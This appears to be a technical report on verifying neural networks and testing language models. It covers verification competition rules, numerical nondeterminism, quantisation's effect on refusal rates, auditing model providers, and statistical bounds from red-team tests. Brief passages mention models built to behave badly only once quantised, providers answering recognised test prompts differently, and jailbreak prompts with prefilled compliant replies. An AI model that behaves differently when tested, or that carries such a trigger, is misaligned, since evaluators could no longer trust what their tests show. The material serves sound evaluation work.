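If the constraints describe a violation, "unsat" means that the property holds, and "δ-sat" means that it fails or would fail if the constraints were changed numerically by at most δ. Both answers can be true at once, as they are for *x*² ≤ −0.0000005 with δ = 0.000001. The procedure may then return either, so two correct tools can give different answers to the same problem.

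The reason for accepting this ambiguity is that the exact question can be impossible to answer. If the constraints may contain the sine function, no algorithm can decide all of them. Gao and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always choose between "unsat" and "δ-sat" for sines, exponentials and many other functions, as long as every variable has a limited range. Applied to a margin with δ = 0.008, their proof works like this:

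1. Choose a grid of inputs so fine that the margin at any permitted input differs by less than 0.002 from the margin at some grid point nearby.
2. Compute the margin at every grid point with an error below 0.001.
3. If any computed margin is below 0.004, return "δ-sat". The true margin there is below 0.005, which is within the loosened limit of 0.008.
4. Otherwise, return "unsat". Every true margin on the grid is above 0.003, so the margin is above 0.001 everywhere.

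The procedure never has to determine whether a number is exactly zero, which is often impossible with finitely many digits. A grid over all the pixels of an image would be far too large, so practical solvers work with boxes of inputs. They discard boxes that cannot contain a solution and split the rest, much as in branch and bound. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes one such solver, dReal, which also produces logical proofs of its answers.

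A "δ-sat" answer may be a false alarm, but Gao and colleagues argue that it is still useful, because a system is hardly safe if a tiny disturbance would make it unsafe. A mathematician trying to prove a theorem can try again with a smaller δ.

An "unsat" answer rules out violations of the constraints as written, but it doesn't guarantee a margin of at least δ. The smallest margin could be 0.0000001. If rounding in the deployed network can lower the margin by 0.00001, the engineer should use the verifier to check whether any permitted input has a margin of 0.00001 or less. If the answer is "unsat", every permitted input has enough margin to allow for the rounding.

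### How the verification competition changed its rules

The organisers of VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, have to judge disagreements between tools without knowing most of the correct answers. A tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so one borderline case judged incorrect can cancel the points from fifteen correct answers.

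In 2025 the organisers found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results, one with no allowance and one with an allowance of 10⁻⁶. The regular track had 62 incorrect results without the allowance and 495 with it. Most came from SobolBox (55 and 437), which looks for extreme outputs by sampling and optimisation, so its claims that a property holds are not proofs. The other tools together had 7 and 58.

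With the allowance, each tool lost as many accepted proofs as it gained incorrect results. In total, 433 accepted answers of "no violation" became errors, 51 of them from tools other than SobolBox. Some of those 51 may have been correct proofs of the property as written. The allowance also swapped the tools in fifth and sixth place.

Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026:

- The input must satisfy the specification exactly.
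- If the output in the organisers' reference run also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any proof of that property.
- If the output violates the property only with an allowance of 10⁻⁴, the tool earns full points, but other tools' proofs stand.

Suppose a property requires a positive margin, and a tool submits a permitted input whose margin in the reference run is 0.0000005. The three sets of rules treat it differently:

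| Rules | The counterexample | Another tool's proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, no allowance | Not valid | Stands |
| 2025, allowance of 10⁻⁶ | Valid | Counts as incorrect |
| 2026 | Earns full points | Stands |

Requiring exact inputs prevents a tool from enlarging the permitted set. The allowance on outputs protects a tool that finds a real violation on its own hardware when the reference run doesn't reproduce it. Because a counterexample that fails in the reference run can't refute a proof, the 2026 allowance can be a hundred times larger than the 2025 one without penalising correct proofs. However, two contradictory answers can both earn full points, which is acceptable in a competition but doesn't help someone decide whether to deploy the network.

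The verdict still depends on one implementation. The reference run uses a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that runs neural networks, on the processor of the machine type the team chose. If the exact margin is 0.00000001 and the reference run returns −0.00000001, the counterexample is valid under the rules, and a correct proof about the network in real arithmetic counts as an error. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the software version makes such verdicts reproducible but not independent of the implementation.

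An engineer can check a single disputed counterexample by computing its exact margin and then running the same input on the deployed network. The exact computation is possible because a ReLU network only adds, multiplies and compares, and its stored weights are all fractions. If the exact margin is positive and the deployed one is negative, both tools were right, and the deployed network violates the property. If both margins are positive but tiny, this input is not a violation, but rounding could still cause one at another permitted input, so the engineer needs a proof that leaves more room for rounding error.

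### What the 2026 error counts measure

In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools had incorrect results in the regular track:

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on sentence classifiers, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | All on logic puzzles |
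| ACT | 10 | 7 on shifted images, 3 on aircraft collision avoidance |
| SobolBox | 2 | Both on image generators |
| CORA | 1 | Logic puzzles |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These numbers include missing and invalid counterexamples, so they do not measure rounding errors, or even false proofs. Agate, an early-stage tool, wrote its counterexamples incorrectly because of a last-minute bug. In the sentence-classifier benchmark, other tools showed 662 properties to be false, and Agate was penalised 661 times. It probably found most of the violations but reported them wrongly. Its developer has since fixed the bug.

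Without Agate, the total falls from 1,135 to 180, but the published counts still don't separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples. A false proof is much more dangerous, because anyone can detect a faulty counterexample by running the network on it. Anyone choosing a verifier should ask for the two counts separately.

### Benchmarks with known answers

A false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every task in the competition's vision-transformer benchmark. According to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

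Zhou and colleagues build networks with counterexamples that only the benchmark's designers know about:

1. For half of the inputs, they pick a nearby point at random and assign it a wrong class.
2. They train the network to give the wrong answer at that point by a small margin, and to resist attacks everywhere else.
3. They run a stronger attack and discard the counterexamples it finds.

Half of the inputs have a planted counterexample, so any verifier that reports a proof for one of them must be wrong. Each counterexample violates the property by only a small margin, because an attack would find a larger error more easily. The other inputs have no planted counterexample, which keeps developers from assuming that every property is false. The 206 counterexamples, spread across 26 networks, exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

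The competition includes a version of this benchmark, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, whose tool got one of the 60 tasks wrong. The competition's logic puzzles also have known answers. Fifty of the properties are true and 50 are false, and four tools solved all 100. Passing either benchmark shows that a verifier avoids certain bugs on certain networks, but the verifier may still fail on a property with less slack or a network with different operations.

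### Comparing real runs with computed bounds

Another check tests the intermediate bounds that a verifier computes. Suppose the verifier computes that a unit's value always lies between 0.2 and 0.7. A tester runs the network on thousands of permitted inputs and records the unit's value each time. A value of 0.8 proves that the bound is wrong, even if the verifier's final answer is right. ACT includes a check of this kind.

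The check needs no known answers, so a tester can apply it to the network about to be deployed. It can miss errors because the sampled inputs may never reach the extreme values. A small discrepancy, such as a value of 0.7000001, may only reflect rounding in the run, and the tester can rule that out only with a proven bound on the rounding error.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, unlike a bare claim that none exists. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), proving a mature verifier correct would be close to infeasible because the program is so large and complex. Instead, the verifier can output a proof of its claim, and a much simpler program called a proof checker can check it.

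Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added this ability to Marabou. They illustrate it with a network that has two inputs, *p* from 2 to 3 and *q* from −1 to 1. The first ReLU receives *p* − *q*, the second receives −2 times the first one's output, and the second one's output is the network's output. The property is that the output never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof assumes a violation and finds a contradiction in each of three cases:

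- **The first ReLU is off.** This requires *p* − *q* to be at most 0, but it is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- **The first is on and the second is off.** The output is then 0, but a violation needs at least 0.25.
- **Both are on.** The second ReLU's input is −2*p* + 2*q*, which is at most −4 + 2 = −2, but it must be at least 0.

For each case, the verifier records how to combine the network's equations to reach the contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a combination exists whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and redo the arithmetic, which requires no search.

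On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, producing proofs added an average of 5.7% to the running time, and checking them was usually much faster than the original verification. The method works for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activation functions, but not for smooth ones such as the sigmoid.

Proofs can become very large because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) remove facts that the verifier derived but the proof doesn't need. Their best method makes proofs 37–82% smaller and cuts checking time by 30–88%, but adds 7–20% to verification time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proves the property for a smaller, simplified network and adds a second proof that the result carries over to the original.

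### The checker's own arithmetic

A checker that rounds can make the same kind of mistake as the verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. Rounding hardly matters when a value must be at least 0 and the proof shows that it is at most −2. But if the proof shows only that the value is at most −0.000000001, rounding error could have created the contradiction.

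*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents a checker that uses arbitrary-precision numbers. It runs more slowly than the C++ version, but it is written in Imandra, a language in which the checker can also be proved correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* reports that later work completed such a proof, producing the first certified proof checker for neural networks.

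Even a perfect checker doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network. Few users will receive a proof unless they ask for one. The competition doesn't require proofs yet, but Ladner and colleagues describe making them mandatory as a longer-term goal.

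## Testing and deploying a language model in different arithmetic

Chatbots are far too large for the proofs described so far, so claims about their safety rest on tests. Developers often run these tests in one kind of arithmetic and deploy the model in another. The deployment servers may use different chips or process more requests at once, and a copy on a laptop may store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. A refusal rate measured in testing may therefore not hold for the deployed model.

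### How one changed token changes the rest

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and under greedy decoding (also called temperature 0) the software picks the token with the highest score. In exact arithmetic, the same prompt would always produce the same text. But rounding depends on the order of the additions, and if the top two tokens are almost tied, a different order can reverse their ranking. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer may then change too.

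In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included his date of birth. Then 992 said he was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

The cause was the load on the server, which determines the batch size and therefore how the software splits long sums. The same batch would give the same result every time, but users can't control who else is sending requests. Even when a request is processed alone, its output can vary. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that on Nvidia's H100 chip, the default attention software caused Qwen3-8B to give different outputs when the same prompt was repeated.

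*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between the top two token scores and how much changing the chip moves it. A gap of 0.1 means that the first token is about 10% more likely than the second, and about 1% of tokens have a smaller gap. In bfloat16, changing the chip moved the gap by a median of 0.063. When the software stored the weights in bfloat16 but calculated in float32, the median change was about 0.00002.

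These figures give a rough estimate of how often tokens change. About 0.6% of tokens have a gap below 0.063, and half of the shifts widen the gap, so about 0.3% of tokens change in bfloat16. In a 300-token answer, the chance of at least one change is about 60%. With float32 calculations, the chance is about 0.03%. Cooper and colleagues found that ten times more precision makes changes ten times rarer, but no rounding error is small enough to rule them out.

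### Different text, similar scores

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, over 90% of one reasoning model's answers diverged in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in float32. In bfloat16, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 combinations was 1.0 percentage point on MATH500 and 9.2 points on AIME 2024, a maths contest. AIME has only 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points.

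A model's text can change a lot while its average score barely changes. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school maths problems under three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because most of the changes in the answers cancelled out.

Refusals behave similarly. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports that batching changed 0.51% of the safety labels assigned by an automatic scorer in three small models. A reviewer then read 63 candidate cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour, which lowers the estimate to about 0.16%. Across 15 models, automatic scoring gave rates from 0% to 2.39%. Changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81, so batching did not make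 these models less safe overall.

Some differences that look like rounding effects have another cause. The prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, and Cooper and colleagues found that up to 37.6% of the answers could diverge for that reason alone when a test was spread over two days.

### What reproducible output costs

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. Kadadekar used vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, to rerun 55 prompts whose labels had changed in earlier tests. With the standard version, 22 labels changed, and with the batch-invariant mode, none did.

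SGLang, a similar program, has a deterministic mode, which LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, keeps the faster kernels but stops the batch from influencing which of them the software uses. The costs vary widely:

| Method | Cost compared with normal operation |
|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels (Thinking Machines Lab) | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 answers |
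| SGLang's deterministic mode, 8-billion-parameter model (LMSYS) | 34% slower on average |
| Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, larger models (Xin and colleagues) | 1.67 to 10.3 times the time per token |
| Detent, same models (Xin and colleagues) | 1.04 to 1.17 times the time per token |
| Float32 throughout (Yuan and colleagues) | Twice the time and memory |

Some of the longest delays that Xin and colleagues measured came from overloaded servers. Throughput can also fall when only some requests need reproducible output. According to *LLM-42* (2026), one such request can force its whole batch onto the slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56%.

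All of these methods except float32 work only if the type of chip stays the same. Cooper and colleagues also made three types of chip add numbers in the same order. In their tests, only one problem still produced different text, and its final answer was the same.

A mode labelled "deterministic" still needs testing. The deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang both passed Xin and colleagues' main tests, but *Vosti* (2026) found mismatched scores in both after varying other settings, such as how the server divides long prompts. Making output reproducible also doesn't make it safer, since a deterministic server will repeat an unsafe answer every time.

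### Quantisation and refusal rates

Quantisation usually changes a model's behaviour more than batching does. Quantising a model to 4 bits rounds each weight to one of 16 values and reduces the model to about a quarter of its 16-bit size. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared 4-bit copies of three small models with the 16-bit originals.

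Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts in 16-bit and 34.8% in 4-bit. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so its lower compliance doesn't simply mean it was safer. In another test, Kaya gave the models 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. An automatic judge found that Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content 18.0% of the time in 16-bit and 24.2% in 4-bit. The increase appeared larger under human labels, at 19 points, but the range was wide (6 to 33). The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

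The 8-bit copies showed no significant shift. In the second test, they changed the label on 3–10% of prompts, but the overall rates moved by at most 1.2 points.

The size of the rounding error doesn't explain the 4-bit results. When Kaya replaced the real errors with random ones of the same size, the rates moved in both directions and the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the shift. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, didn't significantly change the behaviour of Llama or Qwen2.5. A developer therefore can't tell from the number of bits whether a particular copy is safe.

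Averages can hide these differences. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured how often models refuse 250 safe prompts. From float16 to 4-bit, the refusal rate rose by 22.4 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the average over all models only moved from 18.6% to 19.1%. In 8-bit, the average was 19.6%, and no model's rate changed significantly.

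Earlier audits that Kaya cites also disagree. One found that some quantised copies changed refusal rates by up to 57 points, while no Q4_K_M copy changed them by more than 3. These results come mostly from small models, so they may not hold for the largest ones. A developer can also deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantised.

### When a shift of one percentage point matters

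Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 25 of 500 hostile prompts, a failure rate of 5%. At 95% confidence, the sampling error is about 1.9 percentage points. Now suppose that the deployed arithmetic raises the true failure rate by one point. The effect on the decision depends on the limit:

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Distance from 5% | Left after sampling error | Effect of a one-point shift |
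|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 3.1 points | None |
| 7.5% | 2.5 points | 0.6 points | Could change the decision |
| 6% | 1 point | Nothing | The test is already too small |

With 50,000 prompts, the sampling error would be only 0.19 points, so the shift would be the larger problem. A one-point shift would also be serious for a model with a 0.1% failure rate, because it would make failures eleven times as common.

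Running the same prompts on both versions makes a shift easier to detect. Suppose five labels change, all from safe to unsafe. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way about 6% of the time, so this is some evidence of a real shift. But if 25 labels change to unsafe and 20 to safe, the net shift is still one percentage point, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 55% of the time. If labels change at that rate, a tester needs about 3,500 prompts to measure the shift to within one percentage point.

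### Checking which model a provider ran

Customers who use a model through a company's service see only its answers, and the company can save money by running a smaller or quantised model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao, Liang and Guestrin in which the outputs of 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models did not match the published weights.

A customer could check a provider by running the same prompt on a trusted copy of the model and requiring identical text, but honest providers would often fail this test because their chips round differently. Allowing more differences between the two texts would let honest providers pass, but a quantised model may then pass too.

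*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reduces the disagreement between honest runs by having the provider and the checker select tokens with the same random seed. The checker can then calculate which token the provider should have chosen. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens match. For each mismatch, the checker measures how far the provider's token fell short of the expected one. It averages this shortfall over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

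With false alarms limited to 1%, this method detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, storing the model's attention memory in 8 bits. If the provider also sends compressed records of the network's internal values, two tokens can be enough to detect 4-bit weights.

The threshold depends on which runs count as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled runs from different types of chip, the variation for Qwen3-30B-A3B was large enough to hide a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. On matching hardware, the change was detectable within a few thousand tokens. Software from Hugging Face differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit attention memory did, so they left it out of the main pool. Including it would let more altered models pass, but without it the test could flag an honest provider that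 uses that software, so the customer has to decide which differences are acceptable.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce many wrong accusations. If 20 out of 1,000 providers substitute a model and the check catches all of them, it will also flag about 10 honest providers, so about a third of the providers it flags will be honest. Repeating the check helps if the false alarms are random, but not if a provider's chips always differ from the reference in the same way.

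Less detailed checks miss more changes to a model. In a small simulation, *FlashProve-Next* (2026) compared values only at the boundaries between layers. The detection score was 1.00 for a different model and 0.76 for 4-bit weights, but only 0.03 for 8-bit floating-point weights. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tried to detect quantisation from the model's output text alone. This worked almost perfectly for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters but no better than chance for one with 8 billion. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider can also evade statistical tests by using the substitute model for only some requests, or by recognising likely test prompts and answering them with the real model.

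Reproducible inference would make the threshold unnecessary. With a system like Detent, anyone who has the same model, chips and settings can rerun a request and check that every bit matches.

### Testing the exact version or bounding the difference

The simplest solution is to test the version that will be deployed, using the same weights file, inference software, chips and prompt template. The test should also use realistic traffic, because traffic affects batch sizes. In the example above, testing the deployed version on 500 prompts would measure its failure rate to within about two percentage points, even if we didn't know how that version differed from the original.

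Bounding the difference makes more sense when the original test would take too much work to repeat, for instance because experts spent months attacking the model. The developer can then run a large set of automated prompts on both versions and add the difference to the original result. If the original failure rate is 5% with a sampling error of 1.9 points, and the measured difference is one point with an error of one point, the upper bound is 5 + 1.9 + 1 + 1 = 8.9%, which meets a limit of 10% but not one of 7.5%.

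This calculation assumes that the automated prompts reveal the same shift as the original test would, but that assumption can easily fail. In Kaya's tests, the 10-point drop in Llama's compliance disappeared when the jailbreak prompts stayed the same but each reply started with "Sure, here is".

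## Bounding a failure rate from test runs

Suppose a chatbot answers all 520 prompts in a safety test acceptably. Its observed failure rate is zero, but its true rate may be higher. The tester can rule out only rates that would have made zero failures unlikely.

### No failures

Let *p* be the true failure rate, and assume that each run fails with this probability, independently of the others. The highest rate that the tester can't rule out follows in three steps:

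1. One run succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* runs succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
2. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

The solution is the 95% upper confidence bound, because any higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. No failures in 520 runs gives a bound of 0.57%, and none in 2,100 gives 0.14%. The formula also gives how many runs a test needs. Ruling out a rate of 10⁻³ takes about 3,000 clean runs, and ruling out 10⁻⁹ takes three billion. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6.

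Statisticians call this the rule of three. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, traces it to work by Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. The 95% means that the method gives a bound at or above the true rate in at least 95% of tests. The probability that this particular chatbot's rate is below the bound can be different, because it also depends on what the tester believed beforehand.

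Two common formulas work badly when no run fails. The textbook margin of error is proportional to the square root of the observed rate, so it gives 0 ± 0. Hoeffding's inequality is valid but loose, and for 520 clean runs it gives a bound of 5.4%, while the exact formula gives 0.57%. The gap widens as the rate falls. To bound the rate at 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, the exact formula requires 4.6 × 10⁹ clean runs, compared with 2 × 10¹⁸ samples in Levy and Perl's calculation.

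### Some failures

The Clopper-Pearson method extends the same reasoning to tests with failures. If *k* of the *n* runs fail, the upper bound is the rate *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 5%:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over *i* from 0 to *k*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* runs out of *n*. When *k* is 0, only (1 − *p*)ⁿ remains. Software can solve the equation directly, because the answer is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*, the form that *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses. For small rates, the results are close to these:

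| Failures | 95% upper bound | Runs needed to rule out a rate of 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17.0/*n* | 17,000 |

A lower bound is the failure rate at which *k* or more failures would have a 5% probability. For a two-sided 95% interval, the tester uses 2.5% at each end. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this method to Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%.

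A tester who insists on zero failures will often reject a good model. A model with a true failure rate of 10⁻⁴, a tenth of the 10⁻³ limit, has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If the tester plans 4,750 runs and permits one failure, the chance of passing rises to 92%, and the bound is still below 10⁻³.

### The cost of relative precision

Estimating a rate takes far more runs than showing that it is below a limit. The standard error of the observed rate, its typical distance from the true one, is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Dividing by *p* gives the relative error, which for small *p* is about

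1/√(*n* × *p*)

The relative precision depends only on the expected number of failures, *n* × *p*. A relative error of 10% requires 100 expected failures, and so 100/*p* runs. For a rate of 10⁻³, that is 100,000 runs, compared with 3,000 to rule the rate out. To be within 10% of the true rate with 95% confidence, the tester needs about 384/*p* runs instead of 100/*p*.

Few release decisions need this precision. If the limit is 10⁻³ and the true rate is 10⁻⁵, it is enough to show that the rate is below the limit. Estimating the rate to within 10% would take ten million runs and would not change the decision.

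### What a red-team test can prove

Kaur applies these formulas to red-team tests, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. AdvBench, one of the most widely used public sets of prompts, has 520. The table shows that 520 prompts without a failure are weak evidence when failures are rare. The last column gives the number of runs without a failure that would halve the odds that a model has the stated failure rate rather than half that rate.

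| True failure rate | Chance of no failure in 520 prompts | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% | Prompts needed to halve the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 138 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 1,386 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 13,862 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 138,629 |

Suppose a developer claims to have cut a failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, and an auditor thinks it equally likely that the claim is true and that the rate is still 0.1%. Seeing no failures in 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at a rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%. That result lowers the auditor's probability that the rate is still 0.1% only from 50% to about 44%.

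Kaur considers how well test runs can distinguish a failure rate from half that rate. If a developer can run at most 100,000 prompts, Kaur calculates that even a test with no failures cannot halve the odds of the higher rate when that rate is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. For such rare failures, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. A developer who can generate and grade ten million prompts automatically would lower this limit to 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. The limit also depends on the comparison, because distinguishing a rate from half that rate is harder than ruling out a much larger one. Even so, 100,000 runs without a failure give an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁵.

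Kaur argues that improving the test is more efficient than enlarging it. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. The team is then nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. Getting equally strong evidence from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure, if the unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and the safe one on 0.05%. A high attack success rate doesn't show that a test is good. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of safe ones, five failed attempts by that team provide less evidence than one by the first team.

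These percentages are illustrative, and the real values are hard to measure. To measure the 90%, the team needs to attack models already known to be unsafe, which developers seldom report doing. The number of attempts is also easy to overstate, because a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the previous one, count as a single attempt.

### Why testing struggles at very high reliability

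Software engineers debated this question long before chatbots. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight-control program with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, or one failure per ten billion hours. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

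Part of this obstacle has disappeared for neural networks that process each input separately. Butler and Finelli's system had to run in real time, but an image classifier that takes a millisecond per image can process three billion images in 35 days on one machine. Obtaining three billion independent, realistic images with correct labels is harder. A network that controls a vehicle is still closer to the original problem, because its failures can depend on long sequences of events.

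Butler and Finelli also rejected the popular shortcut of having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, and the program runs once a second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If the failures aren't independent, the system's failure probability per hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Showing that two versions almost never fail together takes as much testing as showing that the whole system almost never fails.

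Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. It is no safer to assume that AI models checking one another fail independently. Tan cites work by Kim and colleagues that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models.

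The calculations also assume that the failure rate is constant. If it changes with the weather, the users or the length of a conversation, a test has to cover each set of conditions, and the total number of runs grows.

### Bayesian answers

A Bayesian assessor starts with a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. This can reduce the testing needed if the assessor has other evidence, such as the record of similar systems.

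Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed how little a failure-free test adds to a weak prior. For an assessor who starts out ignorant, the probability that a system will run for another *t* hours without failure, after *t*₀ failure-free hours, is *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and an even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours first. A strong prior reduces the testing needed, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. To conclude from a thousand-hour test that a system has an even chance of surviving a million hours, an assessor must essentially believe so before the test begins.

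The choice of prior also matters for more modest claims. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many clean runs an assessor needs to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 tasks. If every failure rate is equally likely at first, the assessor needs 4,602. They then keep only the probability that this prior gives to each of three ranges of failure rates, and assume the worst distribution within each range. The number rises to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on the ranges. After one failure, it is between 52,000 and 63,000. With some vaguer priors, no number of later successes is enough after a failure.

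Confidence can grow much faster if the assessor assigns some probability to the program having no faults. This can be reasonable for a short program that somebody has analysed thoroughly, but hardly for a chatbot.

If an assessor doubts that test results are independent, additional failure-free runs can lower their confidence in a system. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models an assessor who assigns a 5% probability to test results being positively correlated. Under worst-case assumptions, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁴ rises at first as failure-free runs accumulate, then falls towards zero.

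A very long clean run starts to look suspicious. A system that fails once in 100,000 independent runs has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing a million runs without failure. But if all the tests are too easy, or the checker can't recognise a failure, a clean result is almost certain however many runs there are. As clean runs accumulate, a flawed test becomes the more plausible explanation. An assessor can reduce this doubt by adding known failures to the test and confirming that the checker catches them.

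### Combining a partial proof with sampling

A proof that covers most inputs can make the test much smaller. Suppose a verifier proves that a program never fails outside a remainder, and that a share *w* of the inputs in real use fall inside it. The overall failure rate is then *w* times the failure rate inside the remainder. If *n* random inputs from the remainder produce no failures, the rate inside it is at most about 3/*n*, so the overall rate is at most 3*w*/*n*. For an overall limit τ, the tester needs

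*n* = 3*w*/τ

Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, work this out for a failure rate limit of 10⁻⁹. With no proof, the test takes three billion runs. If the unproved share is 10⁻³, it takes three million, and if the share is 10⁻⁶, it takes 3,000. An unproved share of 10⁻⁹ or less needs no testing, because even a program that failed on all of it would meet the limit.

The saving is large only if the proof covers almost all inputs. A proof for two-thirds of them would still leave a billion runs to do. The tester also has to know *w*. If the remainder receives 10⁻⁵ of the inputs instead of 10⁻⁶, the 3,000 clean runs establish a limit of only 10⁻⁸. The calculation assumes that the tester knows the distribution of inputs exactly, which may be realistic for a controller with a few sensors but not for a chatbot. The proof has to hold for the deployed network, because runs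 inside the remainder can't reveal a rounding failure outside it.

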